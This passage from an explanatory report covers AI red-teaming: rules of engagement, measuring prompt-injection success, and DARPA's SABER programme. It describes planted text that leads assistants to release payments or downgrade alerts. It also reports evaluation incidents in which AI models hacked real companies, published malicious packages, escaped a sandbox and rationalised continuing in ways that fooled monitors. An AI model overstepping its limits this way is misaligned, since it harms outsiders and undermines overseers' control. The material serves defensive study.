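Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, agree that AI red teams should learn from cybersecurity but want red-teaming to cover more than attacks on a finished system. They divide it into work on the model and work on the whole system, and the system-level work runs from the first idea to the system's retirement. At the first stage, a red team should ask whether the organisation needs AI for the task. At the invented bank, someone could have asked whether the assistant needed the power to release payments. A team that only follows the emulation plan is unlikely to ask this, because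 the plan's third step depends on the assistant having that power.

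## Running the test and judging the result

The invented bank has a plan for scenario B, in which text planted in a customer's message makes the assistant release a held payment. The testers will manipulate a system that can move money, so they first need written permission and firm limits. Afterwards they have to interpret results that may differ between runs.

### Rules of engagement

Rules of engagement are an agreement on what a red team may attack, how, when, and when it must stop. In a conventional test, the scope lists computers, accounts and networks. For an AI-enabled system, Allahbakhsh and colleagues want the authorisation to cover behaviour as well, by specifying whether testers may plant instructions, change documents that a model looks up, poison test data or trigger the model's tools. If the bank's agreement covered only its servers, a tester who wrote a misleading message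 to the assistant might exceed his authority.

Sinha and colleagues divide the duties between the organisation that hosts the test and the red team:

| Host organisation | Red team |
|---|---|
| Sets the scope, the desired results, the attackers to imitate and the evidence it wants | Contributes its experience, puts the host's goals first and follows the agreed rules and threat model |
| Gives reasonable legal protection to testers who act in good faith | Acts in good faith and stays within the limits |
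| Sets a policy for disclosing weaknesses and allows publication after a grace period | Reports weaknesses according to that policy |
| Settles who will coordinate disclosure with other affected parties, and keeps the red team informed | Coordinates disclosure if that is its job, and otherwise asks about progress |

This division assumes two parties, but the bank's language model belongs to a third, the supplier. Sinha and colleagues note that the usage policies of leading AI providers often don't protect good-faith security research. The bank should therefore get the supplier's written permission. It should also test through a separate account, so that customers don't lose the assistant if the supplier blocks the testers for sending suspicious messages. The test messages should use invented customer data, because they may leave the bank.

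The agreement should also say which parts of the test run on the live system and which run on a copy. A copy keeps customers' money safe and lets the team repeat an attack hundreds of times. But it may lack a setting that someone has changed on the live system, and it has no analysts on duty who could notice the attack. The bank could use a copy to measure how often the assistant complies, then run a few complete campaigns on the live system with its own test accounts.

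Poisoned data needs a separate rule because its effects can outlast the test. In scenario C, testers put false verdicts into a copy of the training data. A classifier trained on that copy will still reflect the false verdicts after the team has deleted them. The bank should keep a register of everything the testers plant, keep the copy out of the monthly retraining, and delete the copy, any classifiers trained on it, and any backups.

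Sinha and colleagues want the rules to set red lines that prevent incidental losses. The bank's team could agree to stop if it touches a real customer's payment, reaches a system outside the scope, loses its logs or finds signs of a real attack. The agreement should name someone who can halt the test at any hour, including at the weekend, when the fraud group prefers to work.

### Security tests that reached real companies

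Nobody in the table of duties is responsible for checking that a test can't affect outsiders. In 2026, several AI companies learned how important this check is. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes exercises in which the company's Claude models had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The instructions said that the models had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that had built the test environments.

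In one exercise, the fictional target shared its name with a real website. In four runs, a model that had trouble reaching the fictional target attacked the real company instead and got into a database containing several hundred rows of live data. In another exercise, a model published a malicious package in a public software library, and 15 real systems ran it. In the third, a model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped after concluding that the target was real.

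Anthropic found these six runs by reviewing 141,006 runs. The two affected organisations it managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions. In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January, that its first search had missed.

Meta and Google had similar cases, also in tests by Irregular. According to the news site ComplexDiscovery, Meta confirmed that a misconfiguration gave its model Muse Spark 1.1 internet access and that the model exploited a weakness at another company. OECD's *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026) adds that the model modified the other company's systems, but ComplexDiscovery notes that Meta has not confirmed this.

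Google's Gemini hacked into three companies' systems during a cybersecurity test in May. One company had the same name as a fictional target, Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* reports. Google told Reuters that the model had stopped in all three cases, that the companies had been informed and that the tester had since changed its processes, according to Financial Express' *How Google Gemini hacked 3 companies during AI safety tests*. The tester, Irregular, says it has fixed all known issues on its side, ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports.

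In these tests the AI model was the attacker, whereas the bank's assistant is the target. But the bank's red team might use an AI agent to write and send its messages, and the assistant also has tools. The bank needs a boundary around each that holds whatever the model does.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that telling Claude it had no internet access may have led the model to question whether the systems it found were real. Anthropic now asks evaluators to state limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of as claims about the environment. This is sensible, but a model can still disregard an instruction, so instructions alone cannot enforce a test's limits.

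Testers can't count on a model to stop itself either. Anthropic's researchers later took the model that had stopped and restarted it from points in the same record. It continued the attack in most runs, so the original stop, which Anthropic had found somewhat reassuring in July, may have been luck. The researchers also built a simulated exercise that could only be solved by going outside the permitted scope. The model that had published the malicious package took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in about 30%. Anthropic is unsure how well these simulations predict behaviour on real systems.

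The company has also revised its July view that the incidents were closer to operational failures than to model failures. It now finds that the models tended to interpret evidence in ways that justified continuing, and were willing to risk harm to complete a task. This bias can also mislead automated monitors. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning after a run would have missed the malicious package, because it accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated.

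A technical barrier would have prevented these particular incidents, but a single barrier can also fail. OpenAI's models escaped from an isolated test environment in July by exploiting a previously unknown flaw, and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic has therefore adopted several layers of protection and asks its outside evaluators to do the same:

- Tests run without internet access by default, and evaluators check the isolation before each one.
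- Before the real runs, the model tries to escape from the environment under close human supervision.
- A monitor that knows the permitted scope watches each run and ends it if the model goes outside.
- Evaluators confirm that the task has a solution, because a model that can't reach its target often looks for another way.

Some tests need live internet access. The UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave a Claude model this access, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions online. For such tests, Anthropic says it will work with evaluators to find out whether they can reliably detect and halt a run that goes outside its scope.

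The invented bank can apply the same principles. It should make it technically impossible for payments from the test accounts to leave the bank, rather than rely on telling the testers or the assistant that all the payments are dummies. The team can check this before each run by trying to send one cent to an outside account that the bank owns. It should also check that no dummy account number matches a real one. If the team uses an AI agent, the team should confirm that the held payment is still there, because the agent may otherwise look for a real customer's payment.

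### Deciding in advance what counts as success

Testers should write down what counts as a successful attack before they begin. Otherwise they can look through hundreds of replies and call the strangest one a success. Allahbakhsh and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical alert-sorting assistant. It summarises alerts, looks up threat information, recommends a severity for each incident and can recommend closing a case. A person must approve any destructive action, but the assistant influences which cases analysts look at.

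The objective is that the assistant must not downgrade, close or fail to escalate a serious incident without sufficient evidence and an analyst's confirmation. The attacker is an outsider who has no password and cannot see the assistant's instructions or alter the model. However, he can plant a sentence telling automated systems to treat related alerts as false alarms. He can put it in the parts of an alert that attackers choose, such as file names, email headers and web addresses, or on a web page that the assistant will look up.

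The attack succeeds if the planted text makes the assistant do any of the following:

- rate a serious incident below the threshold for escalation
- leave relevant signs of an intrusion out of its summary
- recommend closing the case despite evidence of an intrusion
- start or recommend a procedure that avoids escalation when the rules require it
- present the attacker's text as authoritative evidence for a lower severity.

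Badly worded summaries and harmless false statements don't count. Analysts may interpret the criterion about relevant signs differently, so the testers could list the signs that each summary has to mention.

Allahbakhsh and colleagues then have the testers choose a known alert and fix the assistant's configuration. The testers first run the alert without the planted text to confirm that the assistant escalates it, then add the text and run it many times. For each trial, they record the assistant's output, the final state of the case and the full configuration, including the settings that control how much the answers vary. If someone changes the instructions partway through, the team should report the earlier and later trials separately because they test different systems.

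If a model's answers vary between runs, testers should repeat the baseline about as often as the attack. Suppose the assistant downgrades the alert in 12 of 60 runs with the planted text and in 10 of 60 runs without it. The text then has little or no effect, and the assistant is unreliable even when no one is attacking it.

Allahbakhsh and colleagues set out a minimum evidence record with nine elements. For scenario B, the bank could fill it in like this:

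| Element | The bank's record |
|---|---|
| Threat model | A five-person fraud group with a customer's access, up to $50,000 and a month to work |
| Operational objective | The bank releases no held payment based on text supplied by the payer |
| Influence surface | Customer messages that enter the assistant's prompt |
| Scenario | The steps of the emulation plan |
| Induced behaviour | The assistant's instruction to release the payment |
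| Objective violation | The payment stays on hold in the same case without the text |
| Reproducibility | Number of trials, success rate, model version and full configuration |
| Operational impact | The money that a campaign could release before the bank reacts |
| Remediation | Human approval, less authority for the assistant, or better separation of customers' text |

Allahbakhsh and colleagues reject findings such as "the model was fooled" as too vague. The bank can't tell from such a finding who could repeat the attack, how often it works or which control would stop it.

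### What a success rate can prove

The evidence record requires a number of trials but doesn't specify one. Allahbakhsh and colleagues say the number should depend on the system's impact, how much its behaviour varies and how severe a violation would be. Some arithmetic helps turn these factors into a number.

Suppose the bank's testers send the assistant 60 messages containing planted text, and none of them works. If each message has a probability p of success, the chance of 60 failures in a row is (1 − p)^60. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with this result, the testers set that chance at 5%:

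(1 − p)^60 = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049

Sixty failures therefore still allow a true success rate of up to about 5%, at 95% confidence. If the rate were higher, a clean result would occur less than one time in 20. The probability that the rate is below 5% also depends on what the bank had reason to believe before the test, so it isn't necessarily 95%. For any clean result, the upper limit at 95% confidence is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials.

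The calculation assumes that every trial has the same chance of success, that the trials are independent and that the testers would have noticed any success. The messages must also be representative of the attack. Sending the same clumsy message sixty times, for example, would give only weak evidence about whether a fraudster who writes better messages would succeed.

A low success rate may give little protection against an attacker who can keep trying. If each message has a 2% chance of working, the chance that at least one of 100 works is:

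1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 0.87

This 87% assumes that the tries are independent, that the chance stays at 2% and that the bank doesn't react. If the bank froze the account after five suspicious messages, the fraudster's chance would be just under 10%. If a few wordings always worked and the rest never did, the tries would not be independent, and repeating a failed wording would gain the fraudster nothing. He could also do better than 87% by learning from each refusal.

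An assistant that complies with 2% of malicious messages would pass the bank's 60-message test about 30% of the time. To rule out a rate of 2% or more at 95% confidence, the testers would need 149 trials in which the assistant never complied. A campaign's chance of success also depends on its length, so the bank needs to know how many messages a fraudster could send before anyone noticed. At 2% per message, he would have an even chance of making the assistant comply after about 35 messages.

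The same calculation weakens Google's assurance about Gemini. The model stopped in all three incidents, but at 95% confidence that result is compatible with a failure rate as high as 63%. The incidents were also not a random sample of the situations in which a model might have to stop.

Testers can bias the success rate without meaning to. If they try 50 wordings once each and one works, they have found a candidate, but one success is poor evidence of how often that wording works. They should measure its success rate in new trials and fix the number of trials in advance, because stopping as soon as they get the result they want would make the rate misleading.

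### Five possible outcomes

A test can end in more ways than a pass or a fail. Allahbakhsh and colleagues distinguish five outcomes, which the assistant that sorts alarms can illustrate:

| Outcome | Example | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed penetration | A planted web page repeatedly makes the assistant downgrade a serious alert | Treat the risk |
| Conditional penetration | This happens only if the assistant may read outside web pages | Change the setting or add a control |
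| Behavioural susceptibility | The text makes the summary sound calmer, but the assistant includes every important sign and escalates the alert | Monitor, test further or reduce the assistant's authority |
| Non-security model failure | The assistant downgrades the alert just as often without the text | Pass the problem to the team responsible for quality |
| No observed penetration | The assistant escalates the alert in every trial | Record exactly what the team tested |

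Classifying a penetration as confirmed or conditional can require judgement, since every attack depends on some conditions. Testers can check whether the condition holds in the system that people use. If an attack works only when an assistant reads outside web pages, and every analyst's assistant does so, calling the penetration conditional would understate its urgency.

A non-security failure may become a security problem. An assistant that downgrades one alert in six without any attack is already useful to an intruder, who only has to trigger six alerts and hope that analysts miss the one that matters. In the terms of Allahbakhsh and colleagues, nobody has yet established a feasible route for an attacker, but the security team should still look for one before it passes the problem on.

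The fifth outcome is the easiest to overstate. Allahbakhsh and colleagues stress that it covers only the tested scenarios under the stated assumptions. If the invented bank's 60 trials all used typed messages, the result doesn't cover scanned letters, text already in the case notes, or an attacker with more time or a copy of the bank's filter to practise on. The bank could write "no release in 60 typed messages, using this model and these instructions", which a busy director is less likely to read as "the assistant is safe".

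Allahbakhsh and colleagues might rate even a frequent failure as less severe if later controls reliably stop it. The bank should therefore report separately how often planted text produces a release instruction and how often the payment passes the later checks.

### Revising the estimate of risk

Test results should change the bank's estimate of its expected loss. Before the test, the bank estimated a 4/11 (about 36%) probability that its assistant was weak at resisting planted text. A campaign would succeed 60% of the time against a weak assistant and 5% of the time against a strong one.

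Suppose the testers run three complete, independent campaigns and all of them fail. To revise the estimate, the bank multiplies each starting probability by the chance of seeing this result:

strong assistant: 7/11 × 0.95³ ≈ 0.546

weak assistant: 4/11 × 0.40³ ≈ 0.023

The revised probability of a weak assistant is 0.023 ÷ (0.546 + 0.023), or about 4%. The same method gives the other possible results:

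| Successful campaigns out of three | Probability of a weak assistant | Chance that the next campaign succeeds | Expected loss a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 36% | 25% | €200,000 |
| 0 | 4% | 7% | €58,000 |
| 1 | 55% | 35% | €281,000 |
| 2 | 97% | 58% | €468,000 |
| 3 | 99.9% | 60% | €480,000 |

Human approval of every release would cost €150,000 a year. The bank would therefore do without it if all three attempts failed, and pay for it if even one succeeded. It would have made the wrong decision if it had treated one success in three as reassuringly low.

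The revised figures still assume two attempts a year and independent campaigns. The bank's model also allows only two kinds of assistant, so the estimated success rate can't fall below 5%, however many campaigns fail. After dozens of failures, the bank would have reason to ask its experts whether an even stronger assistant is possible. After a result that fits neither kind, such as six successes in 20 campaigns, it should also reconsider the two success rates.

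The bank must not count the 60 failed messages as 60 failed campaigns in this calculation. The success rate could still be 4.9% per message, and at that rate a fraudster who sent 100 messages would almost certainly get the assistant to comply at least once. The later checks might still stop the payment, but the 60 trials didn't test those checks.

### When to test again

A test result applies to the system as it was when tested. Allahbakhsh and colleagues list changes that can make the result out of date: a new model, revised instructions, different documents, added tools, wider permissions, accumulated memory and changes in how people use the system. They recommend rerunning known attacks before each change and watching the live system for signs such as unusual tool use or repeated attempts to get around its rules. They treat continuous testing that doesn't disrupt normal work as an unsolved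 research problem.

The amount of retesting should depend on the change. If the bank rewords the assistant's instructions, it can rerun the planted messages automatically on a copy. If it raises the €10,000 limit, the assistant may behave as before, but the bank must recalculate the loss and check whether its later controls work for larger payments. A new tool could create a route that the old plan did not cover, so the bank must update its threat model before deciding what to test.

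Some changes happen without anyone approving them. Case notes build up, analysts start trusting the assistant's summaries, and fraudsters change their habits. The bank should set a deadline for the next test even if nobody plans to alter the system. It should test sooner if other banks report a similar attack or it logs more suspicious messages.

Testers also need to run enough trials to show that a repair worked. Suppose planted text succeeded in 10% of trials before the bank added a filter. Ten failed attacks in a row would then be weak evidence that the filter worked, because the old system would have produced the same result about 35% of the time. The bank would need 29 failed attacks in a row to be 95% confident that the success rate had fallen below 10%. It should then also run the version of the test that lets testers reword the text.

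## Testing autonomous vehicles and drones: DARPA's SABER programme

The invented bank can send its assistant the same planted message hundreds of times. An attack on a self-driving vehicle is harder to repeat, because the light, the weather and the vehicle's position change from one run to the next. DARPA, a research agency of the US military, has set up a programme called Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) to test such attacks outdoors. It announced the programme in January 2025, in a notice that SAM Daily's *Future Program* (2025) reproduces.

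According to DARPA's *SABER* web page, the security risks of AI-enabled systems on the battlefield "remain largely unknown". DARPA therefore wants to build a red team that can serve as a model for other military testers, with tools and written procedures they can reuse.

Most demonstrations of attacks on AI have taken place in laboratories. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) explains that researchers there control the data completely and can see inside the model. An adversarial patch, a printed pattern that makes an image classifier miss an obstacle, may fail outdoors, where a moving vehicle's camera captures it from changing distances and angles, perhaps with glare on it.

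An attacker in the field can also attack in ways that a laboratory study leaves out. In an interview for SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, SABER's manager, Nathaniel Bastian, complained that people concentrate too much on the model. An enemy could also interfere with the sensors, the data links or the surroundings in which a vehicle collects its training data.

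DARPA describes its red team as emulating a potential adversary, but the team has no documented attacker to copy, so SABER is closer to adversary simulation.

### Any route, provided the AI fails

SABER's testers may use any route of attack as long as it affects the system's AI components. In *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, his slides for a meeting with bidders, Bastian (2025) divides attacks into four groups, including electronic warfare, which here means jamming or deceiving radios and sensors.

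| | Effect on the AI components | Effect on other parts |
|---|---|---|
| **Hacking or electronic warfare** | In scope, such as breaking in to alter the model | Out of scope, such as hacking the steering directly |
| **Attack that uses AI methods** | In scope, such as placing a patch that the model misreads | Out of scope, such as using AI to help hack the steering |

DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), the original solicitation to bidders, also allows testers to hack a vehicle to copy its model if the copy helps them attack the AI later.

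The rule is unclear for some attacks. In DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), a bidder asks about attacks in which the AI's output is correct but exploits a weakness in the software that receives it. DARPA accepts these if they have the intended operational effect, but in reply to a similar question it says it has no interest in creating cyber effects. The rule could therefore allow or exclude an attack using a sign that the vehicle reads correctly but whose text crashes the navigation software.

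The rule suits DARPA's purpose of finding out what weaknesses AI adds. The US military already has an established process for testing cybersecurity, and a red team allowed to hack the steering directly might never attack the AI.

An organisation that wants to know its largest risk needs a wider scope than SABER's. An attacker who has broken into a vehicle's computer may find it much easier to switch off the motor than to corrupt the model, but SABER's testers would have to ignore that option, so their attack tree could omit the easiest attack. At the invented bank, the same rule would allow testers to steal the classifier file to help evade it, but not to steal customer records or bribe an analyst to release a payment. The bank could use SABER's rule for one test, but it should choose that test from a list that includes every attack route.

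### A ground vehicle and a drone

SABER has two nine-month exercises. Contractors develop the attack tools, a government team uses them, and other research teams supply the systems under attack.

| | Ground vehicle | Drone |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Drive across terrain to a goal | Complete a reconnaissance or strike mission |
| Red team's aim | Reduce average speed | Reduce the share of missions that succeed |
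| Likely sensors | Optical and thermal cameras, GPS, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light | Optical and thermal cameras |
| Programme months | 5 to 13 | 14 to 22 |
| Location for bidders' travel budgets | Seattle | West Point, New York |

One bidder assumed that the ground vehicle would use RACER, software from another DARPA programme, and DARPA's answer neither confirmed nor corrected this. *Autonomous "Grand Challenge" program from DARPA reaching endpoint* (Daigle, 2026) reports that RACER can drive a vehicle off-road without GPS or a premade map. If the bidder was right, jamming GPS alone should achieve little. DARPA told the same bidder that the red team would have to consider several sensors.

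The drone's AI lets it continue without a human pilot if an enemy jams the operator's radio link, so the AI is a defence against jamming. An attacker can respond by jamming the link and then feeding the AI misleading sensor data. SABER will measure how much such an attack reduces the drone's success rate. To decide whether to install the AI, a commander would also need to know how often a drone without it succeeds under the same jamming.

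Each exercise includes four experiments of about a week, in its first, third, sixth and ninth months. The first uses only existing tools and provides a baseline. The later ones add the contractors' new tools to test Bastian's hypothesis that having the latest techniques makes a red team more effective at assessing these systems.

This design makes it hard to separate the effect of the new tools from the effect of practice. By the ninth month, the red team will have spent eight months learning about the same kind of vehicle, so it might do better even with its old tools. DARPA could check this by repeating the baseline attacks in the last experiment. The vehicle may also change, because the red team will share its findings with the developers, who could repair some of the weaknesses even though improving the vehicle's defences is outside SABER's scope.

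A week also limits the number of missions a drone can fly. Suppose it completes eight of ten missions without an attack and five of ten under attack. Chance alone could easily produce that difference, so the testers would need more missions before they could attribute it to the attack.

SABER will also compare levels of access, from white-box to black-box and "hidden-box". DARPA doesn't define hidden-box access, but it presumably means that the attacker cannot query the model. The original solicitation rules out giving the red team passwords or the model's internal parameters in advance, but DARPA later told bidders that it would provide different amounts of information to see how much access matters. Protecting the model file may be enough to prevent attacks that work only with white-box access, but it gives little protection against attacks that work equally well with black-box access.

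Data-poisoning tests will depend on whether the developers retrain their model on data that the red team has poisoned. One bidder asked whether the developers would definitely do this, and DARPA did not guarantee it. This is realistic, since an enemy would have no guarantee either. But if the developers never use the poisoned data, the test can't show how much damage the data would have done.

### The effectiveness formula

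DARPA scores the red team with one number:

R = 1 / (θP·P + θT·T + θC·C)

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its performance without one. T and C are the time and cost of preparing and delivering the attack, each scaled between 0 and 1. The three θs are weights for how much each factor matters, and in Bastian's version they add up to 1. A more damaging, faster or cheaper attack makes the sum smaller and R larger.

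Suppose an attack slows a vehicle from 10 metres a second to 4, so P = 0.4. If T = 0.5, C = 0.3 and the weights are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25:

R = 1 / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.3) = 1 / 0.4 = 2.5

DARPA expects R to rise above the baseline by 10% in the second experiment, 20% in the third and 40% in the fourth. If the baseline were 2.5, the final goal would be 3.5, and the weighted sum would have to fall from 0.4 to about 0.286. The red team could achieve this either by slowing the vehicle further, to about 1.7 metres a second, or by leaving the speed at 4 metres a second and cutting the time and cost of the attack by about 57% each. A reader told only that the team had met its 40% goal would not know which of these had happened.

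The formula can also give an attack that does nothing the same score as one that stops the vehicle, though few commanders would consider them equally worrying. With these weights, an attack that leaves the vehicle at full speed scores about 2 if it takes almost no time or money, and an attack that stops the vehicle completely scores 2 if it takes the maximum of both.

DARPA says it designed the measure to show a range of trade-offs instead of a single best attack, and Bastian's slides plot performance, time and cost on separate axes. This is a reasonable defence if DARPA reports all three values along with R. An analyst could then ignore cost if the attacker is a wealthy state and give it weight if the attacker is a small armed group.

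### Two problems in the slides

Bastian's slides define N as the system's performance under attack and B as its performance without one, so P = N/B. But for the drone, they label B "mission success rate" and N "mission failure rate". Read literally, these labels make R fall as an attack becomes more successful.

Suppose a drone completes 80% of its missions when it is not attacked. A weak attack reduces this to 60%, and a strong one to 20%. Time, cost and weights are the same as before.

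| | R if N is the success rate | R if N is the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Weak attack: 60% succeed, 40% fail | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| Strong attack: 20% succeed, 80% fail | 3.1 | 1.4 |

Using the failure rate gives the weak attack the better score. The full solicitation avoids this problem. It uses the same performance measure with and without the attack, requires P to lie between zero and one, and describes the aim of the drone exercise as reducing the success rate. The label in the slides is therefore probably a mistake, perhaps because that column lists the red team's goals.

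The slides also call 1/R "a proxy measure for operational security risk", but 1/R falls as risk rises. In the vehicle example, R rises from 2.5 to 3.5 when the attack becomes more damaging, faster or cheaper, which lowers 1/R from 0.4 to about 0.29. 1/R is therefore closer to a measure of safety. The solicitation says that the formula more directly measures the performance of the government's red team, and doesn't describe 1/R as a proxy for risk.

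Using R instead of 1/R would correct the direction but still not measure risk, because the formula leaves out how often an enemy attacks and how much harm each successful attack does. Suppose two vehicles each have to travel six kilometres, and an attack slows both from 10 metres a second to 4, so the journey takes 25 minutes instead of 10. The delay could be fatal if one vehicle is carrying a wounded soldier, but may not matter if the other is delivering food for the next day. R is 2.5 in both cases, and it would still be 2.5 if enemies attacked one route every day and the other once a year.

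Speed and mission success are also incomplete measures of harm. An attack that hid obstacles from a vehicle could leave its average speed high until it crashed. A drone that abandons a strike and a drone that hits the wrong target have both failed, but hitting the wrong target could be far worse. SABER's testers would need to record these outcomes separately, or harmless and disastrous failures could receive the same score.

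R also cannot show whether the ground vehicle or the drone is more vulnerable. DARPA will choose how to scale time and cost after the baseline experiment in each exercise, and it may change the weights from one exercise to the next. A higher R for the drone could therefore reflect only a different scale.

### Results so far

DARPA does not appear to have published any results by October 2026. It had told bidders to expect a start in early November 2025, but the first known contracts began later. HigherGov's *HR001126CE029* (2026) lists 51 bids and a Lockheed Martin contract worth up to $4.7 million, running from February 2026 to January 2028. SAM Daily's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026) reproduces the notice of a $3.9 million award to BAE Systems, dated 1 February 2026. In May, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a $4 million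 contract to develop physical attacks and take part in field tests.

If February 2026 was the programme's first month, the ground vehicle exercise began around June 2026 and should end around February 2027. The drone exercise would then run from about March to November 2027. The red team may already have its baseline and its first results with the new tools. The public may never see them in full, because exercise participants need Secret clearance and contractors need DARPA's permission to publish.
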